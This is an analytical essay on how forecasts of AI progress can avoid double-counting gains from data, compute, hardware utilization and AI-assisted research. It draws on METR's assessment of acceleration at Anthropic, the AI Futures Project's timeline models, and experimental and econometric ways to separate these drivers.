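Most estimates of algorithmic progress count all the improvement that compute growth doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that this improvement comes mainly from data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it close to what benchmarks test. Meta trained the older Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

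An experiment supports this view at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares open model recipes and open datasets published between 2019 and 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets range from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to much larger collections filtered by a trained classifier. Better data accounted for most of the improvement. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Scale-dependence is one reason for caution, because a design that helps in large runs may show little of its benefit in small ones.

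Results about training data may not carry over to large runs either. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering data helps small training runs but hurts sufficiently large ones, which do best with all the data. The MIT team found published evidence that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain is claimed for one newer dataset.

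The difference between data and algorithms matters when compute growth slows. Buying expert-written examples or cleaning text takes relatively little compute, so gains from better data of this kind could continue. Gains from synthetic data and distillation would probably slow, because both depend on large models whose compute is normally left out of estimates of algorithmic progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding distilled models. Including them lowered the estimate only from about 6-fold to 5-fold a year, which is mildly reassuring. But developers rarely disclose distillation, and the team suspects that even a frontier model such as o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

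### Better use of chips counted twice

Gains in hardware utilization can be counted as both compute growth and algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives the example of a company whose training run uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outside analyst who estimates compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% utilization has already included that gain, so multiplying the compute estimate by the software improvement counts it twice.

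The essay suggests that this may explain part of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that such improvements now amount to about a fourfold gain a year, though it notes that its author has never trained a language model.

The cost of matching GPT-2 shows why it matters which gains count as algorithmic progress. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, an open project called nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's rough split is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. The total cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, but learning algorithms contributed only about 1.3-fold a year. A forecaster who treated the full 2.5-fold annual fall as algorithmic progress, then added gains from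 cheaper hardware or better data, would count those gains twice.

### Do laboratories or dates explain the difference?

In the statistical model of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, every developer has the same algorithms at a given date, but in reality some laboratories are well ahead of others. If the ones with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the benefit of those methods is attributed to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with small budgets are the most efficient, the estimate is too high. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the published one for this reason.

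Even without differences between laboratories, compute tends to rise with release date, and Ho, Denain and colleagues got very different estimates of algorithmic progress from the same models depending on how they accounted for this. When they estimated the effect of compute from all the models at once, ignoring dates, that estimate included some of the improvement in methods, and algorithmic progress for the most capable models came out at about 2.7-fold a year. When they fitted compute and date together, it came out at about 20-fold a year.

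The same problem limits any forecast of a compute slowdown. Tadepalli uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates to attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. If algorithms improve independently of compute, horizons would keep growing at 46% of the current rate after compute stopped growing, and halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by only 27%. In Whitfill and colleagues' own model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 50%, and stopping it would eventually bring horizon growth close to zero. Both versions fit the past equally well, because frontier compute has never stopped growing for long while research continued.

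## How should a forecast count AI's own contribution to AI research?

Algorithms could keep improving through a compute slowdown if AI systems did more of the research. Forecasters often represent this with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster progress is with AI's help than without it. But researchers already use AI, so the recent trend includes some of its help. A forecaster who multiplies that trend by the full research multiplier counts this help twice.

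The correct adjustment is a ratio:

future pace = trend pace × (future multiplier / average multiplier during the trend)

Suppose the ECI rose by 15 points a year while AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.2, and the forecaster expects that multiplier to rise to 1.8. The future pace is 15 × 1.8/1.2, or 22.5 points a year. Multiplying 15 by 1.8 counts the existing speedup twice and gives 27 points a year. After two years, that forecast is 9 points too high, a little more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the multiplier stays at 1.2, the forecaster should add nothing to the trend, however useful AI is to researchers.

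### Three sources of speed in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 along with a model of when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, a system that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of the group's methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need.

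The method starts from a doubling time of about four and a half months. An optional superexponential term makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. A research multiplier shortens the remaining doublings further as AI takes over more of the research.

Ten doublings lengthen a horizon about 1,000-fold. At a constant four and a half months each, they take 45 months. The superexponential term cuts this to 29 months, and a research multiplier averaging 1.5 cuts it further to about 20. With the superexponential term alone, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its starting length.

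Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but faster since 2024. Critics charged that the group had used this speed-up to support more than one of these terms, both to justify the short starting doubling time and as a sign that growth was superexponential. The group replied that the terms represent distinct mechanisms.

The reply is right about the mechanisms. Horizons could grow superexponentially without any help from AI, for example if the skills needed for a one-month task are nearly enough for a one-year task. AI help shortens the calendar time a given amount of research takes. A short starting doubling time doesn't rule out a superexponential curve either, since a steep trend can keep getting steeper.

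A forecast does double-count if it credits the same speed-up in full to both superexponential growth and AI's help with research. A fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4.5 is a speed-up of 1.56. Four doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before would explain nearly all of it, and so would a rise in the research multiplier from 1 to 1.56. If both had happened in full, the doubling time would have fallen to 2.9 months, which nobody had observed. The more of the speed-up a forecaster attributes to superexponential growth, the less they can attribute to AI's help. The one-time gain from reasoning models could also explain part of it. The multiplier also has to start at 1 on the date of the starting doubling time, because that doubling time already includes whatever help AI was giving.

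The group accepted several corrections to the model that together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. Because the group defended keeping the three terms separate, this 27-month shift doesn't measure how much double-counting had distorted the forecast.

Later progress was also slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Assuming too much acceleration would produce a shortfall like this, but so would many other errors.

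### How the AI Futures Model rearranges the terms

The group's AI Futures Model of December 2025 calculates the time horizon from effective compute, rather than adding the terms to a trend of horizon against date. When AI helps with research, software improves faster, which makes effective compute grow faster. Superexponential growth in this model means that each further order of magnitude of effective compute brings more doublings of the horizon than the last one did. An algorithm that AI helped to discover therefore enters the forecast only once, as effective compute.

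Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the original version used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. They call an AI an Automated Coder if the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They now see large weaknesses in using time horizons this way. It isn't clear which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon is enough. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the relation between time horizon and effective compute is, so their predictions differ greatly.

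The new structure still lets a forecaster use the same evidence twice. Nobody observes effective compute directly, so when horizons grow unusually fast, effective compute may have grown faster, or each order of magnitude of it may have lengthened horizons more. A forecaster who raises both estimates in response to one jump repeats the problem in the 2025 model.

In August 2026, the group added coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies, as another way to set the requirement. The group estimates how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extrapolates until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Subtracting 1 isolates AI's contribution, because an uplift of 1 means no help. When uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, AI's contribution doubles, although engineers become only a third faster. Lifland and colleagues prefer this method. It also helps avoid double-counting,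 because a forecaster can compare uplift during the trend with uplift now.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company by a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

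Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

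Including unreleased models changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged.

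The trend may have both jumped and steepened. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if growth afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. A forecaster who prefers this fit should start from the level after the jump and multiply the earlier growth rate by 1.63. Multiplying it by 1.9 instead would count part of the jump again.

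When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In either case, a forecaster can't apply Anthropic's 1.9 to the whole industry.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the current speed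 to AI.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's help alone would make it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. Dividing the speed-up on a log scale instead gives 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67.

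The result changes a good deal with METR's two estimates:

| Current pace relative to the earlier one | AI-driven speed-up if AI explains 80% | If AI explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval for Anthropic) | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 (central estimate for Anthropic) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 (high end for Anthropic) | 2.4 | 1.9 |

dprkay reads METR's graph as showing a recent AECI trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A forecaster can extend the recent pace of 29 or multiply the earlier pace of 15 by 1.9, which gives the same answer. Multiplying 29 by 1.7 gives 49 points a year and counts AI's help twice. Multiplying 15 by 1.7 gives 26, which is correct only if the other causes of the speed-up have stopped contributing.

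The mix of causes may have changed while the overall pace stayed the same. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the overall pace was already 1.9 times the old pace in May, other causes added 0.7 of the old pace then and add less than 0.2 now. A forecast that extrapolated AI's rise from 1.2 to 1.7 but ignored the decline in other causes would project an acceleration that the AECI didn't show over those months.

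The right baseline depends on the question. Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already giving some help. If that help sped up progress by an average factor of 1.1, and AI now speeds it up by a factor of 1.7 relative to that period, progress is about 1.9 times (1.7 × 1.1) as fast as it would be with no AI. A forecast that extends the trend from METR's comparison period should use 1.7, while an estimate of AI's total contribution should use 1.9.

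Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Did something else cause the acceleration?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that has since discussed METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in which AI's help plays little part. The blogger points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 occurred at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later. If so, each company sped up once, and a forecaster who doubled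 the pace for 2024 and again for 2025 would expect four times the original pace, which neither company has reached.

Epoch AI's public index partly supports this. The best score kept rising at roughly its earlier pace up to Claude Fable 5, so part of Anthropic's rapid growth was catching up with OpenAI and then passing it. But that comparison ends in June 2026 and leaves out unreleased models, which METR could see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also complicates the late-RL explanation, because Anthropic had already trained it to reason by February 2025. The explanation may hold for late 2025, where METR also suspects causes other than AI, but not for the current pace.

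Computing power for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the software speed-up, measured on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can increase the compute it uses for experiments without changing how fast its main training runs grow.

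Published spending figures can't settle the question. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's quarterly computing bill had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total isn't limited to research. R&D compute would also have to have grown faster than before to explain an acceleration, so steady fourfold annual growth wouldn't explain one.

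If Tadepalli is right, a forecast built from inputs needs a smaller figure for AI's help whenever it counts R&D compute separately. Using METR's full 80% and then adding the gain from more experiments would count the experiments twice. Hiring could be counted twice in the same way. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

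### How much faster must researchers be working?

Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the help that AI must be giving each researcher. Her calculation passes through four quantities, and each step adds an assumption:

| Quantity | Speed-up | Assumption needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability progress | about 2 | METR's estimate is right, and most of the speed-up comes from AI |
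| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | about 2–3 | Training compute grows no faster than before |
| Research labour when the speed-up began | about 4–9 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has sped up |
| Research labour now | about 10 | Ideas have become harder to find since then |

The first step adds growth in training compute to growth in algorithmic efficiency, both measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 while compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the old total, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

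Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple version of Greenblatt's formula in which both exponents are one half. If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Speeding up progress by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

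Tadepalli's objection has its largest effect at this step. If R&D compute had risen by the same factor as labour, both inputs would need to rise only 2- to 3-fold, so the researchers' speed-up would be 2 to 3 instead of 4 to 9. Greenblatt's exponents alone change the range less, to about 3.5 to 7.4 with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and no extra compute.

Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more labour. She guesses that, after several months of accelerated progress, the necessary labour speed-up has reached about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Her guess is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

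The 10 is a measure of serial labour acceleration, which everyday reports of productivity may not match. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speed-up of 4 as AI helping the company as much as if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people wouldn't achieve the same thing, since they would have to coordinate and some work can't be divided.

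Other measurements give lower figures, though they cover different quantities. In a METR (2026) survey of AI use, people reported that AI increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by a median of 3 times. Respondents estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR sees some reason to doubt that the effect is this large. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and estimated that researchers sped up by more than 2 times in every model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

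We can run Cotra's calculation forwards to see what these figures would mean for overall progress. With equal shares throughout and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a labour speed-up of 12 makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. A labour speed-up of 2 gives only 1.4 for algorithms and 1.2 overall. The staff reports therefore fit METR's assessment, while the survey's figure is much too low to explain it. The staff reports and the survey don't necessarily conflict, because the survey took place months earlier and Anthropic's staff have access to stronger models.

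### Why the links can't be multiplied together

The figures in Cotra's calculation describe one speed-up at different stages of the research process. AI makes labour faster, faster labour improves algorithms sooner, and better algorithms raise capability. Multiplying 2, 3 and 9 to get 54 is therefore meaningless. A less obvious version of the mistake is to extend Anthropic's recent trend and then apply a labour speed-up of 10, or even the factor of 2.2 that a labour speed-up of 12 would produce, because the recent trend already includes the capability gains from that labour.

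Diminishing returns make double-counting easier. Ideas get harder to find while human research staff still grow at about the old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at the new pace. Suppose the labour speed-up rises from 10 to 20 over the next year. If ideas become harder to find at the same rate, all of the extra labour goes into keeping the pace constant, though a forecaster might take the increase as evidence that progress will accelerate. Only a larger increase would justify a steeper trend.

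In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its AI research is done by AI. This share differs from the resulting speed-up. If AI did half of the work instantly and people then did the other half at their old speed, the project would go twice as fast. A rise in the automated share is also one reason the labour speed-up grows, so a forecast should not include a separate gain for each.

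### If AI explains less, what explains the rest?

A forecaster who doubts that AI caused the acceleration still has to account for it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback from AI to AI research into three stages: a higher ECI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI further. Since progress has sped up, at least one stage must be stronger than expected.

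METR's 80% mainly implies that the first stage is strong, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in useful labour. The less of the speed-up a forecaster attributes to AI, the more must come from the third stage, in which the same research effort now brings more progress. The arrival of RL could have had this effect by giving researchers a productive new method to improve.

A total of 1.9 means that progress sped up by 0.9 of the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, 0.18 is left for everything else, and if it accounts for 40%, 0.54 is left. A forecaster can't accept 40% for AI and keep only 0.18 for the rest, unless the total acceleration was smaller than METR thinks. Nor can they take METR's 80% as evidence of strong AI help and also assume that progress became much easier, because together these would imply a higher total than METR measured.

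Tadepalli disputes Davidson's assumption that labour accelerated while compute growth did not. If growth in experiment compute also accelerated, it could explain some of the increase in total effort, and the first and third stages would both need smaller revisions. The two readings lead to different forecasts because AI's help can grow as models improve, whereas extra growth in experiment compute depends on the company's budget.

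The second stage also matters for how far the acceleration can go. Davidson argues that roughly doubling progress through labour alone rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but that compute could still become one later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as evidence that acceleration will continue, but doesn't consider the question settled.

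### How much help was already in last year's trend?

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's findings into dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. One method extrapolates how much each additional ECI point speeds up research. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of past speed-ups are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. The second date is earlier because both cases use the same estimate of current help, so a lower starting point means that help has grown faster.

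Another of their methods extends the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. This forecast includes AI's current help, because the recent growth already reflects it, but adds no further acceleration from automation.

To include that acceleration, Lifland and colleagues return to the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026. The median date then becomes February 2027. This is a sound way to use METR's estimate because it selects among simulated futures instead of multiplying a finished forecast by 1.7. The selected futures usually also start with better research taste, so the five months between February and July aren't all due to further automation.

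The selection depends heavily on the 1.7 figure being right. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, so few simulated futures qualify. When Lifland and colleagues also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moves later, because AI's help grows more slowly in the futures that meet both conditions than in most of those that meet only the November one. The all-developer figure of 1.4, with 80% due to AI, would imply a speed-up of about 1.3 in November, almost exactly the top of the range that Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected for the year.

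## How can overlapping drivers be separated and each gain counted once?

METR could only guess how much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI's help, because the company's methods, experiments and use of AI all changed within the same few months. Researchers can separate such drivers most reliably by changing them on purpose. Otherwise they have to find models or companies that happened to change one thing at a time, or rely on statistics. A forecaster who has only a trend can still avoid counting a gain twice by recording what the trend includes.

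### Switching each improvement on and off

In a factorial experiment, researchers train a model with every combination of the improvements they are studying. Two improvements, A and B, need four training runs: one with neither, one with each alone and one with both. If G is the compute-equivalent gain over the run with neither, then

interaction = log G(both) − log G(A) − log G(B)

If the interaction is zero, a forecaster can multiply the two gains. If it is negative, the gains overlap, and if it is positive, each improvement makes the other more effective. Repeating the runs with more compute shows whether the interaction depends on scale.

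In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, overlap reduced a predicted 21.7-fold gain (1.34 OOMs) to 7.9-fold (0.90 OOMs). The MIT team allowed for this by shrinking its estimates for individual changes, measured in OOMs, by the same proportion. If we applied that rule to all the changes, one that doubles efficiency by itself would count as a factor of about 1.6. This is simpler than Shapley averaging, but it spreads the overlap across all the changes even if only two are responsible. The team measured the combined gain for only two sets of changes, which isn't enough to identify which ones overlap.

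Testing every combination of just ten improvements would take 1,024 runs at each scale. Researchers can use a well-chosen fraction of those runs if they assume that interactions among three or more improvements are small. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a less demanding practice, which the company calls a scaling ladder. Reflection tests every pre-training change at several scales, which also reveals some of the interactions.

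*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL), two drivers that forecasters often add together. The researchers trained chess models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of each, and tested them on puzzles. When a model had one attempt at each puzzle, RL consistently helped, and the best share of compute to use on RL grew with the total budget. When a model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, RL helped less, and extra pre-training was often the better use of compute. The gain from RL therefore depends on the compute budget and the number of attempts, so a forecaster who measures it with one attempt can't add it to a trend based on many.

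Even a well-designed experiment can exaggerate a gain if the researchers tune the new method more carefully than the old one. The MIT team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD, an older optimizer, with batches of more than 128 examples. Another study found only a very small gap between SGD and the modern optimizer Adam once SGD had the right settings. Experiments also measure improvements that already exist, so forecasters can't use them to predict how soon the next one will arrive.

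### Matched models

When a developer builds one model from another, outsiders can treat the comparison as a small experiment. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, and the two came out less than a month apart. On the ECI, Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is the joint gain from reasoning training and longer answers. To separate these two effects, we would also need V3's score when it writes answers as long as R1's.

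Models in the same family can differ in more than one way. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the Llama 3.1 models were all trained on the same text, so the larger ones had less data for their size. Estimates of progress also vary between families. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 5-fold a year from the original LLaMA models, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. This is close to their estimate from LLaMA 2 but far below their estimate from LLaMA 3.1. A matched comparison is good evidence about that pair or family, but a forecaster needs several before treating the result as typical.

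### Companies that adopted a method at different dates

If one company adopts a method before another, the second company's progress in the meantime shows roughly what the first would have achieved without the method. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, and Epoch AI's scores make a rough version possible for reasoning models.

OpenAI's score rose 13.9 points, from 128.8 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 142.7 with o1 that December. Over almost the same period, Google's score rose 8.0 points, from 127.2 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 135.2 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not a reasoning model. If OpenAI would have improved as much as Google without reasoning, then reasoning added 5.9 points, close to the 6.6 for DeepSeek's pair.

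The result depends heavily on that assumption. OpenAI's own non-reasoning model barely improved, reaching 129.4 in November, so comparing o1 with it gives a gain of 13.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 124 to 137.

Companies also copy one another, which leaves little time to compare those that have adopted a method with those that haven't. Google had a reasoning model on the index by January 2025, and Anthropic had one by February. A company may adopt a method just as it gets more compute or better data, so differences in adoption dates aren't as good as random assignment.

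### Regressions with company effects

With many models and incomplete records, researchers can estimate all the drivers at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and this equation:

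log-odds of score = 0.79 × log(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect captures improvements that all developers share. The company effect captures a developer's lasting advantage, such as better data or engineering, so the statistical model no longer attributes to compute the gains that come from the skill of companies that also have large budgets. The remainder is specific to each AI model.

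The shared effect rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last. Dividing this by 0.79 gives 0.88 orders of magnitude, a 7.5-fold efficiency gain. That is about 3.4-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods, near the low end of the estimates from other methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

Their estimate of shared progress depends heavily on which models are included. They also fitted the equation separately to smaller and larger models from major developers. If we repeat the calculation with those results, the shared gain is about 1.7-fold for the smaller models and 51-fold for the larger ones. Larger models may benefit more from new methods. But each group has only 61 models, and the larger ones gained less from extra compute, so the equation attributes more of their improvement to time.

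An error in measured compute also affects the other terms. Mertens and colleagues split the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. They attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to company differences, which leaves a remainder of −1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. They put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution from compute falls to about 2.2 and the remainder shrinks to about −0.6. Much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency could therefore come from an overestimate of its compute. Compute is still the largest driver in this case, as it is when Mertens and colleagues leave out models with such estimates.

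The study leaves out reasoning models, so it can't determine how much RL contributed. Company fixed effects also capture only a constant advantage, so they don't account for a company improving faster than its rivals.

Regressions on the companies themselves rely on even less data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether research staff can make up for a shortage of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model to the same data, and staff and compute can replace each other in one but not in the other.

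### Why experiments are the best next step

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and from statistics on existing data. They propose experiments that change only the training data, to measure how much software progress comes from data. They also suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers. The best researchers tend to have the most compute, which makes the effects of talent and compute hard to separate. Random assignment would solve this problem, which company effects only reduce.

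One reader replied that existing machine-learning research probably already contains the necessary data. It may for single improvements, but to avoid double-counting, forecasters need studies that test enhancements both separately and together, and Davidson and colleagues found few of these. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has since begun to address the first of Ho and Whitfill's questions.

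Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a good experiment if they interpret its results with a bad model.

### What economists call the residual

Economists faced a similar problem long before AI forecasters did. In 1957, Robert Solow divided the growth of American output into a part due to labour, a part due to capital, and a residual that neither explains. This method is called growth accounting. The residual made up about seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Solow called it technical change, but he used that term for anything that made the same labour and capital more productive, including better education.

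Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that much of the residual came from badly measured inputs. Counting workers misses their improving education, and counting machines misses the extra hours they run. After corrections for such errors, inputs explained 97% of American output growth from 1945 to 1965, up from 52%. Total growth barely changed, so almost all the growth they newly attributed to inputs came out of the residual. Edward Denison objected that they had overcorrected for how intensively firms used their machines, and they later scaled that correction back.

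Algorithmic progress is usually a residual too; Beren describes it as "the remainder after compute". On the ECI's public scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues' frontier trend is about 13 points a year. With their average slope, growing compute explains about 6 of those points, which leaves about 7 for algorithms and everything else. Suppose a new study finds that better data contributed 3 points a year. The residual must then fall from 7 to 4, because the total is still 13. If a forecaster adds the 3 but leaves the residual at 7, the projection rises to 16 points a year and is 6 points too high after two years.

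Poorly measured inputs can also change a forecast's conclusion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year in natural-log units while its research inputs grew by about 1.15, which gives a return of 0.95. In their model, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the return is above 1. But OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, whose staff and compute probably grew more slowly. If including academia lowered input growth to 0.9, the return would be 1.2. Ho and Whitfill also discuss a separate adjustment for compute bottlenecks, which would lower even this return to well below 1.

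### Setting up a forecast of the ECI

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the highest ECI score in September 2028, starting from GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts at 166 in September 2026. The forecaster first has to choose whether to extend the outcome trend or add up inputs. Extending the outcome trend is better here because the question is about total performance, which Epoch AI has measured directly. Adding up inputs would be better if the question were what happens when compute growth slows.

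The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This rate and the starting score come from different editions of the index, which introduces little error. But GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 in the older edition and 162 in the newer one, so measuring progress from an older-edition score to a newer-edition one could add almost a point that comes only from the change of edition.

The forecaster also has to decide how much each answer may cost. Several recent records belong to OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. The standard versions improved by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro is 16.5 points a year, and the difference comes from switching to a more expensive setting. This example forecasts the best score at any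 setting on sale, so it assumes that spending per answer keeps changing as it did during the trend and adds no separate gain for larger budgets. A forecast for a fixed price per answer would need a trend measured at that price.

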